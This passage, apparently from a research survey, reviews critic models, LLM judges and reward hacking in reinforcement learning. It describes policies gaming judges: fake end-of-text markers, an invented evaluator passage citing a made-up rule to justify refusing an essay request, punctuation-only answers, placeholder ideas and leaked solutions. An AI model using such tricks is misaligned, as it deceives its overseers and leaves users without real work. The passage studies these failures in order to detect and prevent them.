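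Xie and colleagues used CTRL as a reward model by having it critique each of two answers several times and picking the one it more often judged correct. It chose the better answer in 64.3% of JudgeBench pairs, about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it was trained only on code. But most of its improvement in judging came from imitation. On CodeContests, its F1 score for telling working programs from failing ones rose from 61.2 to 68.6 after imitation, then only to 69.1 after reinforcement learning.

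### Why good advice needs a separate reward for verdicts

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, investigated why rewarding revisions does so little for a critic's judgment. They trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on grade-school maths with three different rewards, all based on the revised answer:

- 1 if the revision is correct and 0 otherwise
- the correctness of the revision minus that of the original
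- 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one and 0 if the revision is wrong

The first two made the critic too cautious, so it kept right answers intact but fixed few wrong ones. The third made it too aggressive, so it fixed more errors but also made right answers wrong.

The reward produces these habits because a critic can raise its reward by adopting one of them, without getting better at recognising errors. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and that asking for changes would spoil half of the right answers and fix half of the wrong ones. Under the first reward, advising no change earns 0.6 on average and asking for changes earns 0.5. Advising no change also earns more under the second reward, which only subtracts something the critic can't affect. Under the third, advising no change earns 0.12 and asking for changes earns 0.26.

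Xi and colleagues therefore train the critic in two stages. The first rewards only a correct verdict on the original answer. The second keeps that reward, adds the reward for a correct revision, and penalises drift from the first-stage critic. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they report gains of 9.0% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.7% on others.

Tang and colleagues also combine the two rewards, but give the revision reward only when the critic has correctly identified a wrong solution. After reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, their Qwen critic's advice let the policy solve 18.5% of AIME 2025 problems. Further training with both rewards raised this to 21.2%. With a stronger model as both critic and policy, the same step raised the AIME 2025 score less, from 55.1% to 56.3%, and the AIME 2024 score fell from 73.5% to 72.8%. Some of the gains may come from the longer training.

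The policy that receives the advice can have similar problems. If its reward depends only on the final answer, it gets the same reward for correcting an error as for being right from the start. *ReCrit* (2026) instead gives separate rewards for the four combinations of right and wrong answers before and after revision. It also chooses at random whether the feedback supports, opposes or is neutral towards the policy's answer, so the policy can't succeed just by following every criticism.

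### Critique-GRPO: learning from revised answers

CTRL improves answers without changing the generator. *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses critiques in the policy's own reinforcement learning. Its aim is for the policy to learn from questions on which every answer fails, from which it learns nothing under GRPO. After ordinary GRPO training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions.

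Critique-GRPO adds a second chance for such questions.

1. The policy writes a group of answers, which earn 1 if correct and 0 if not.
2. If they all fail, a critic comments on each and the policy revises them.
3. A few of the revisions, correct ones first, join the original answers in the group.
4. The update uses the whole group. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

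Suppose seven answers fail and one revision succeeds. The seven answers alone would give no gradient. With the revision added, the mean reward is 0.125, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failed answer gets -0.125. The update raises the probability of the revised answer given only the question, so the policy learns to give the better answer straight away, as in Constitutional AI. If the revisions all fail too, there is still no gradient.

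Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of critique. The first only states that the answer is incorrect, the second adds the correct final answer, and the third examines the solution step by step. The table gives average accuracy over eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge. Dr. GRPO is the best baseline to compare with Critique-GRPO because both omit the division by the standard deviation.

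| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" only | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Critique-GRPO, with the final answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, step by step | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Telling the policy only that its answer was wrong accounts for over 40% of the gain over Dr. GRPO. That part probably comes from the extra attempt rather than from anything the policy learned about its mistake. The averages also depend heavily on AMC 2023, an exam with only 40 problems. The 7B model solved nine more of them than it did with Dr. GRPO, which accounts for 2.8 points of its 4.4-point average gain.

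Qwen3-8B scored 68.1 when it critiqued its own answers, almost as well as when GPT-4o wrote the step-by-step critiques. This suggests that the policy was not just learning from a stronger model.

The gains also depend on how the update treats the revisions. Adding one random revision to the group raised the 7B model's average by only 0.6 points, and favouring correct revisions added 0.7. Giving more weight to words in the revisions that the policy found unlikely added another 3.1, though again mostly on AMC 2023.

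The content of the critique made a much bigger difference on the questions that the 7B model couldn't solve. Step-by-step critiques led to a correct revision on 55% of them, compared with 7% for the bare statement. Adding the final answer to that statement didn't help, which is surprising, since the policy could have copied it.

### RLAC: naming one fault and checking it

The policy never reads the critique in RLAC (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic). Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, use the critic to decide what to check. A biography can contain 30 claims and a program can fail on countless inputs, so checking everything is expensive or impossible. But an answer is fully correct only if it passes the check it is most likely to fail. The training objective is therefore

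max over generators, min over critics, of E[R(s, a, c)]

where R is 1 if answer a to prompt s passes check c, and 0 if it fails. The critic looks for a check that the answer will fail, an outside validator runs that check, and the winner gets the reward. DPO then trains both models on the results.

For biographies, the critic flags a claim as false and identifies the sentence that contains it. The validator first confirms that the sentence makes this claim, then checks the claim against Wikipedia using a tool called FactScore. One biography stated that the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud was the first woman to lead Friday prayers in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic flagged the description of her as a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. After training, it flagged the claim that the prayer took place in a mosque, with the explanation that it had taken place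 in a church hall.

For code, the critic writes an input that should make the program fail. The validator runs the program and a reference solution on this input and compares the outputs. In one case, a drawing program erased the picture whenever the user resized the canvas. The untrained critic tested it on an empty canvas, where the bug can't show, while the trained critic tested it on a filled one.

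| Eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B | FactScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM, a scalar reward model | 0.723 | – |
| FactTune-FS, which checks every claim | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The gain on code was smaller. RLAC raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, while training on a fixed set of tests instead raised it to 55.9. RLAC used 2,000 problems, compared with about 22,000 problems for the fixed-test training.

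The critic and the generator both learn from the validator's decisions. Without the validator, the critic could earn reward by objecting to true claims, and the generator would learn to avoid statements that attract objections rather than statements that are false. The first part of the biography check also stops the critic from inventing a false claim and attributing it to the text. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's decisions with random ones, a 4-billion-parameter generator's FactScore fell from 0.619 to 0.607. With the real validator, it rose to 0.817.

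Training the critic alongside the generator also matters. With a fixed critic, the generator learned to write less. The FactScore was slightly higher, at 0.825, but each biography contained 17.8 correct claims instead of 21.6. On code, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42% to 34% in three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

FactScore both supplied the reward and scored the final biographies, so we can't tell from the results whether the generator learned to exploit FactScore's mistakes. The code benchmarks are more independent evidence. The check also covers only the claim, so a critic can identify a real error for the wrong reason and still get the reward.

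### CriticGen: one rubric for the score and the rewrite

*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) bases scores and advice on the same rubric so that they don't rest on different standards. One model reads a question and an answer and writes roughly eight criteria for that answer, each with a scale from 0 to 5. A second model takes one criterion at a time and writes a score, a reason, a suggestion and a new answer, in that order. For the answer that confused entanglement with superposition, a criterion might be "names the right concept", with a score of 1. The reason would explain the confusion, the suggestion would be to replace the word, and the new answer would make that change.

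Human raters scored these criteria 3.97 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.33 for a fixed checklist. The second model improved 73.2% of answers and made 6.7% worse. Without this training, the model it started from, Qwen2.5-7B, improved 69.5% and made 10.8% worse.

The best evidence that the critique helps comes from removing parts of it during training. A 4-billion-parameter version improved 73.5% of answers when it wrote all four parts and 62.4% when it wrote only the new answer. Leaving out just the reason or just the suggestion was no better than writing only the new answer, so the reason and the suggestion seem to help only when both are included.

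CriticGen learns by imitation and, unlike CTRL, earns no reward for successful revisions. Its 1.2 million training examples came from GPT-5, and the researchers kept each one only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the scores. GPT-5 also judged whether each rewrite was better, but only on the criterion the rewrite was meant to address, so one that fixed a fault and introduced another elsewhere could still count as an improvement. Du and colleagues list reinforcement learning as future work.

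### Leaked solutions and missing checks

A critic rewarded for successful revisions can do well by solving the problem itself and telling the generator the answer. Suppose four critiques of the entanglement answer give the right word, "superposition", and all four revisions succeed. Four others say only that the answer names the wrong concept, and two of those revisions succeed. Under GRPO, the critiques that give away the answer get an average advantage of +0.58, and the others get -0.58. The critic learns to act as a second solver, and it may no longer help with problems it can't solve.

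This does no harm if a developer only wants correct answers, but it matters if people rely on the critique to find out what was wrong.

CTRL's prompt forbids direct solutions, but its reward doesn't penalise them. In one published example, the program had to decide whether numbers in a circle could satisfy a list of equalities and inequalities. The critique recommended a different data structure and listed the steps for using it. It contained no code, so it arguably complied with the prompt, but the generator could have written a new program from it without identifying what was wrong with the old one. Revisions based on CTRL's critiques were also less similar to the original code than revisions based on the untrained critic's, averaging 0.31 against 0.48 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The difference could be due to leaked solutions or just to advice that called for bigger changes.

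Before the first stage of training, Tang and colleagues screen out critiques that might leak the solution, but their later rewards don't penalize leaking. They and Xi and colleagues also reward correct verdicts. This doesn't prevent leaking, because a critic that has solved the problem can also judge whether the answer is right. Critique-GRPO doesn't train its critic, so the critic is never rewarded for leaking. RLAC avoids the problem because its generator is told only whether its answer passed the check. Researchers could measure leakage by giving the generator the critique without the original answer. If it did just as well as with the answer, the critique would mostly contain a solution.

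All of these reinforcement learning methods also depend on a reliable check. CTRL needs tests, and Xie and colleagues had to remove about 7,600 of the 26,443 problems in their dataset, many of them because of faulty tests or descriptions. A test suite rewards only what it measures. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of programs revised with CTRL's advice ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the originals, although more of the revised programs passed overall.

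RLAC's code dataset had no reference solutions, so Wu and colleagues had a Qwen model write them and kept those that passed the existing tests. A bug that appeared in both the reference and the generated program would go undetected. When they repeated the training with references written by GPT-4o, the average was nearly the same (56.5 instead of 56.6), so errors shared within the Qwen family probably weren't a serious problem.

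Critique-GRPO can take its reward from a program that compares the final answer with a reference, or from the critic's own judgment. The second option is riskier, because Zhang and colleagues counted only 60% of the step-by-step critiques as valid on the questions the 7B model had failed to solve.

Nobody can write a test suite for a message of sympathy or a college application essay. A judge model could decide whether the revision is better, but the critic would then earn reward for any advice that raised the judge's score, whether or not it improved the writing. In the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, revision raised the judge's scores well above the scores human readers gave, even though neither model was being trained.

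## What happens when a policy is trained against a judge that writes

Many developers expect a judge that writes critiques to be harder for a policy to exploit. *UniCreative* (2026), for example, gives robustness against reward hacking as one reason for scoring stories with a judge that writes its own criteria. Measuring a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs can't show whether it is harder to exploit.

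A fair test needs at least two training runs with the same starting policy and the same prompts. The judges should start from the same model and learn from the same labels, so they differ only in whether they write before they score. A gold judge scores the policy's answers throughout training. The runs have to be long enough for the policy to find an exploit, and a person has to read the answers.

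### An experiment with reasoning judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of this kind in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model with public weights, so other models can learn from its reasoning as well as its scores. It gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold judge both labelled the training data for smaller judges and measured the final result.

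The smaller judges all started from Alibaba's Qwen3 models and learned from about 164,000 scored answers. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output the gold judge's score immediately. The reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning and its score. They then trained with GRPO. If the gold score is s and the judge gives ŝ, its reward is

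1 - (ŝ - s)²/81

so a judge that gives 5 to an answer with a gold score of 8 earns 0.89, and one that gives 0 earns 0.21. An invalid score earns -1. This second step mostly fixed the format. Before it, 5 to 10% of outputs were malformed, for instance because the judge repeated itself without stopping, and afterwards fewer than 1% were.

Liu and colleagues then used these judges to train three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, on prompts the judges had not been trained on. With a reasoning judge, a full run took about 120 hours on 64 processors, half of which ran the judge. Throughout training, both the training judge and the gold judge scored each policy on 1,000 held-out prompts.

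With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. Their gold scores rose and then fell, and every policy showed severe reward hacking by the end. A larger judge gave a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues also trained the Llama policy against the 14B judge with KL penalties of four strengths. The policy hacked the reward every time, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty doesn't help.

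Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also got nearly the maximum score from their own judge, but their gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. The 1.7B reasoning judge was too weak to keep gold scores rising. They eventually fell, though less than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size, and from a higher peak.

These curves look like strong evidence that written reasoning makes a reward harder to exploit.

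### Where the difference came from

The comparison is flawed because the reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, while the non-reasoning judges had seen only its scores. Liu and colleagues tested several other judges that help separate the effect of writing from the effect of this extra information. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

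| Judge | What it got from the gold judge | Agreement | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | scores | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | scores and rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | scores | 85.1 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | scores | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, about 43 tokens of reasoning | scores and reasoning | 79.9 | severe reward hacking |
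| 8B, about 200 tokens of reasoning | scores and reasoning | 86.0 | better, but below the last two rows |
| 4B, long reasoning | scores and reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, about 980 tokens of reasoning | scores and reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers does not reliably predict what happens when a policy is trained against it. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge most often, yet policies trained against it hacked the reward. Two versions of the 4B reasoning judge differed by less than one point in agreement, but one led to reward hacking while the other led to rising gold scores.

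The most important comparison is between those two 4B judges, which both wrote out their reasoning before scoring. One had first imitated the gold judge's reasoning, while the other learned only from the gold judge's scores, as the non-reasoning judges did. Policies exploited this second judge much as they exploited the non-reasoning judges. So among judges trained on the same information, writing before scoring did not prevent reward hacking.

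Training the reasoning judge on the gold judge's preferences also mattered. When Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as the judge without fine-tuning it, its scores for the policies rose quickly, but the gold judge's scores rose only a little.

The gold judge wrote the rubrics, a separate list of criteria for each prompt. They raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but they didn't stop a policy from exploiting the trained judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern with rubric rewards on medical questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the score under the training rubrics kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak.

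Longer reasoning gave better results under the gold judge, but this doesn't isolate the effect of thinking for longer either. A judge that imitates 980 tokens of reasoning also learns much more about how the gold judge decides than one that imitates 43. The judge with the shortest reasoning was also trained on fewer examples, about 125,000 instead of 164,000.

A smaller experiment used judges that compare two answers. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. The 8B reasoning judge picked the same winner as the gold judge in 94.8% of test pairs, compared with 90.0% for the non-reasoning judge. As with judges that score one answer at a time, the Llama policy hacked the non-reasoning judge but got high gold scores when trained with the reasoning judge. Comparing all the answers in pairs made training take about six times as long.

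### What the policies had learned

Liu and colleagues then read the answers and found that after 1,100 steps with the 4B reasoning judge, the Llama policy had largely stopped doing what users asked. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused on the grounds that the platform's rules didn't allow essays. It then added a line that made the answer appear to end there, followed by a passage written as if by an evaluator. This passage praised the refusal and quoted an invented rule that banned exactly this kind of request.

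The policy used this strategy consistently in the roughly 100 answers that the researchers inspected. It had learned to manipulate the judge into giving high scores to answers that a user would have found useless, so its high gold score did not reflect quality.

The gold judge wrote out its reasoning and still gave these answers high marks. In the published example, gpt-oss-120b repeated the invented rule as if it were real, concluded that refusing was correct, noted that there was no adversarial content and gave a 9. The high score followed logically once the judge had accepted the false rule as a premise. The instructions had told the judge to check for adversarial content, because early trials had produced answers of this kind. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target the trick, without success.

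In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call this evaluator-level exploitation, in which the policy manipulates the judge itself. They distinguish it from simpler kinds of reward hacking, such as writing longer answers because a reward model favours length.

The steep rise in gold scores after 700 to 1,000 steps probably marks when the policies found such strategies, as Liu and colleagues suggest. An experiment that stopped after 500 steps would have shown a modest, steady improvement and no sign of the later rise.

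This also suggests a different reading of the comparison between judges. Policies exploited both kinds of judge. With a non-reasoning judge, the exploit didn't work on the gold judge, so the gold score fell and revealed the problem. With a reasoning judge that had imitated the gold judge, the same exploit worked on both. The smaller judge may have copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to exploit one could also exploit the other. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they draw a more favourable conclusion about detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning. But it would explain why gold scores rose only with judges that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning, and not with judges that had learned to reason from scores alone.

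### What a model's approval is worth

The trick also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was not used as a judge in training but is the judge in the second version of Arena-Hard. That benchmark uses different prompts from the training set-up, and GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a reference model instead of scoring it alone. The scores below include the benchmark's usual adjustment for style.

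| Arena-Hard v2 score | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 72.5 | 47.9 |

On these figures, an 8-billion-parameter model had nearly caught up with o3, one of the strongest reasoning models when it came out. Without the style adjustment, the policy trained with the pairwise judge scored 99.2 and 97.2, well ahead of every other model. Its answers contained many fake end-of-text markers and repeated self-praise. They also restated the user's request with extra requirements that the policy's answer met and the competing answer did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these additions as the user's own requirements and marked the competing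 answer down.

This result has limits. The policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did much worse on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also come from the same developer, so they may share weaknesses that a judge from another developer wouldn't have.

Even so, the experiment limits what we can conclude from a gold judge's scores. A falling gold score is good evidence of reward hacking, because it shows that the policy's gains don't hold up under another judge. A rising gold score is much weaker evidence of quality, because the policy may have found something that both judges wrongly reward. Such a shared error is most likely when the training judge learned from the gold judge, which is also the setup that gives researchers the most control over an experiment.

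The same doubt applies to any improvement that only another model has confirmed, such as the Arena-Hard v2 gain from training judges on experts' reasons and the win rates reported for CLoud, C2 and meta-rewarding. Many of these gains are probably real, but the scores alone can't show this. Human ratings and tests with known answers provide better evidence. Reading a sample of the answers takes little effort, and here it was enough to overturn the result.

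### The opposite ranking

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the opposite with stories. They compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that only state a choice. They trained their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that gives its verdict without reasoning, on votes from Reddit. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the gold judge's labels. During policy training, each policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and DPO updated the policy.

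At every size, the reasoning judges matched the gold judge's labels more often than the judges that wrote nothing. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the judge that wrote nothing reached a higher peak score from the gold judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67%. In five of the eight settings, the lead was clearly larger than the uncertainty from sampling the comparisons. Each setting had only one training run per judge, so the differences could still be partly chance.

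Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling an average of 130 points from peak to finish, compared with 60 for the others. In one run with a 4B judge and a 4B policy, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 502. Given that drop, the gold judge would be expected to prefer the policy's stories from step 320 about 85% of the time.

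Larger policies seemed to peak sooner. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end of training. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect when they compared two policy sizes.

A more accurate judge could produce a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points during its own training. The version from step 250 was 79.2% accurate and the version from step 300 was 82.3% accurate, but training against the earlier version produced the better policy.

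Raychev and colleagues' design doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either. The reasoning judges were trained with GRPO and the others by imitating the right verdict, so the two groups differed in training method as well as in whether they wrote out their reasoning. The researchers also point out that the gold judge might favour policies trained with judges that work as it does. As a check, they had a larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It preferred the story from the policy trained with a non-reasoning judge in 42 pairs, about what chance would give. They collected no human ratings.

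A high gold score again didn't mean varied or original writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained without reasoning began with the same line.

The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. The reasoning judges of Raychev and colleagues learned from verdicts alone, like the GRPO-only judges of Liu and colleagues, and both led to falling gold scores. In each experiment, the judges that worked most like the gold judge did best. In the experiment where the gold judge reasoned at length, the best judges had copied its reasoning, while in the other, both the gold judge and the best judges gave only verdicts. Two experiments can't establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern if the gold score partly measures how closely the training judge resembles the gold judge.

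### Comparisons with scalar reward models

The non-reasoning judges above are still language models that generate a score or a verdict. A few projects have compared policies trained with a scalar reward model to policies trained with a judge that writes.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, built both types from the same Llama models and trained them on the same 40,500 preference pairs. Only the judge that reasons was also trained with people's written explanations for their choices. They then trained the policy, Llama-3.1-8B, with GRPO on 7,500 prompts. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer from the policy, and the reward was the probability that the new answer was better. The table gives the results with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers.

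| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar | 33.2 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probability, no reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 52.9 | 43.6 |
| Judge's probability, with reasoning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Number of wins, with reasoning | 38.7 | 9.0 | 55.1 | 46.4 |

Models grade the first two benchmarks, while the last two test knowledge and mathematics against known answers. When the reward was based on probability, the judge that reasoned had no clear advantage over the judge that didn't, and it did slightly worse than the scalar model on the last two benchmarks. This is partly because reasoning makes the probabilities extreme, as it did in Constitutional AI, so they indicate little about how much better one answer is than another.

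The method in the last row solves this by having the judge compare the policy's answers with one another and counting each answer's wins. Results improved on all four tests. But the main comparison doesn't include ranking answers by their scalar scores, so the gain may come from using ranks rather than from the judge's written reasoning.

In the three middle rows, AlpacaEval scores rose by six to eight points while scores on the knowledge exam fell by two and a half to four. The drop could be due to forgetting rather than reward hacking, but someone who looked only at model-graded benchmarks such as AlpacaEval would miss it and conclude that these policies had simply improved.

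Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, did collect human ratings. Their judge writes principles and a critique for two pieces of Chinese writing, then scores both. It had learned from far fewer pairs than their scalar reward model and was less accurate on every test of fixed pairs, for example 57.5% against 64.7% on creative writing. The policy trained against the judge was still better than the one trained against the scalar model.

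The difference was large when training began with a base model. The policy trained with the scalar reward began to produce gibberish early in training, yet it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, compared with 8.29 for the policy trained with the written judge and 8.55 for DeepSeek-R1. A separate reward model, which Jia and colleagues had trained on human preferences for their own test prompts, gave the scalar-trained policy 2.83 and the other policy 3.84. The scalar-trained policy's answers were also longer and contained an average of 417 units of self-explanation or self-praise, compared with 58 for the other policy.

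Human raters compared a different pair of policies, which had started from a model already trained to write. They preferred the policy trained with the written judge in 28 of 166 cases and the scalar-trained one in 18, and saw no difference in the other 120. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur almost one time in five. The human ratings therefore neither confirm nor contradict the large advantage seen with the base model.

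The two set-ups also used different reinforcement learning algorithms. Jia and colleagues used GRPO with the scalar reward. With the written judge, they used a method that picks one answer from the group at random, compares the others with it, and gives each answer +1 or -1. This method caps an answer's reward at +1, while a scalar reward has no upper limit. The cap alone might make the reward harder to exploit, even without the critique.

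*SHE* (2025) provides a more independent check on a narrower task, judging how well a product matches a shopper's search. On 13,000 samples of real data, the policy had an F1 score of 77.04 before either reward model was added, 77.31 with a scalar reward model and 77.66 with one that writes critiques. The 0.35-point gap between the two reward models is about as large as random variation on a test of this size.

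| Experiment | Differences besides writing | Length of policy training | Check outside the reward | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | best judges also imitated the gold judge's reasoning | up to 1,200 steps | gpt-oss-120b; researchers read answers | with reasoning, but the answers were deceptive |
| Raychev and colleagues | method of training the judge | about 460 steps | 32B judge trained on votes; second model on 80 pairs | without reasoning, in 7 of 8 settings |
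| Wang and colleagues | human explanations in the judge's training | 7,500 prompts | exams with known answers | little difference until rewards used rankings |
| Jia and colleagues | algorithm, training data, comparing in pairs | – | human ratings of 166 cases | with critiques, but possibly by chance |
| *SHE* | – | – | 13,000 samples of real data | with critiques, by 0.35 points |

The first three experiments compare judges of the same size, so model size can't explain their results. Differences in computation might, because none of the three controls for it, as Jayarao and colleagues tried to do with repeated runs. The GRPO-only judges of Liu and colleagues are partial evidence that extra computation alone isn't the explanation, since they reasoned before each score and policies still exploited them.

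*RRC* comes closest to isolating the effect of the writing, by turning the judge's reasoning on and off while keeping the base model, the preference pairs and the policy's training the same. Across two judge sizes and two kinds of policy, this changed every benchmark score by less than three points, sometimes up and sometimes down. But Wang and colleagues compared the policies only after training, so their results can't show whether either reward would have stayed reliable in a longer run.

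## Which judge errors a policy learns to exploit, and the repairs

Every judge makes mistakes, but a policy can learn to exploit only some of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the answer's true quality plus bias plus random noise, and treats reward hacking as growth in the bias during training. A policy can exploit the bias because a judge that keeps accepting the same kind of bad answer rewards the policy for writing it.

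### What judges that write mistake for merit

Judges that generate text can favour long answers, as scalar models do. They also make some mistakes of their own.

One error that a policy learns to exploit is the judge accepting an answer with no content, such as a single symbol or a phrase that introduces reasoning and then stops. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o wrongly accepted answers made only of punctuation up to 35% of the time. A plausible reason is that language models learn to continue text, so the judge may fill in the missing reasoning itself.

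A judge can also grade a different problem from the one that was set. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained three judges of maths solutions from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One gave only a verdict, one marked each step before its verdict, and one also wrote a reason for each mark. When they used these judges as rewards, the policy learned to attempt the set problem and then add an unrelated one that it could solve, for which the judges gave full marks. With both judges that marked steps, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on separate maths tests fell to almost zero. With the verdict-only judge, the collapse came at around step 400. The judges that wrote more failed sooner, although the timing might differ if the experiment were repeated.

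Only a judge that writes can fill in an answer the policy left out. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to propose research ideas. The judge read a research question, the policy's idea and the abstract of a published paper on that question, and rewarded ideas that matched the abstract. The policy learned to write a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge then worked out an idea in its own reasoning and rewarded the policy because that idea matched the abstract. Salimi and colleagues noticed this by reading answers during training and don't report how often it happened.

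Judges may also reward particular words. In one of Wahi's systems for reviewing contracts, a judge compared an agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge gave heavy weight to certain terms, and a program that rewrote the agent's instructions eventually made the agent open every explanation with a preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faults in contracts. The test had fewer than 20 cases, and a search over prompts doesn't show how quickly a policy would find such an error in reinforcement learning.

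A judge can describe a fault and count it as a strength. Another of Wahi's judges gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. In its written assessment, the judge praised the error handling as defensive.

### Predicting which error a policy will find

A list of a judge's errors doesn't tell developers which one a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict this before training. A policy can earn reward from a bad pattern only if it sometimes writes the pattern and the judge sometimes accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get the pattern's exposure:

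exposure = share of answers with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate × answers per training step

The false-positive rate for a pattern is the share of answers with that pattern that the judge wrongly accepts as correct. Suppose that 1% of a policy's answers announce some reasoning and then stop, and that the judge accepts 60% of these. With 256 answers per step, the judge wrongly rewards about 0.01 × 0.6 × 256 = 1.5 answers a step. The judge might accept another pattern 90% of the time, but if that pattern appears in only 0.2% of answers, it earns about 0.5 wrong rewards a step and is less urgent to fix.

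Lyu and colleagues tested the score on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that solved maths problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared each answer with the correct one. On 471 problems, they measured how often each of seven judges accepted each of 14 known patterns, including symbols, gibberish and bare claims to be correct.

The policy wrote these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too few for exploitation to begin in a short run. The researchers therefore planted them by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, after replacing some with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared at each level.

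They then ran GRPO 36 times for 300 steps each. They counted a pattern as exploited when judge-accepted wrong answers of that kind rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs.

| Predictor | First exploited pattern named correctly | Separates exploited from unexploited patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
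| Policy's rate alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy | – | 0.379 |

The last column, which covers the 24 runs with the four main judges, gives the chance that the predictor ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one (guessing gives 0.5). Accuracy was worse than guessing at predicting which judges would be exploited. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy wrote most often.

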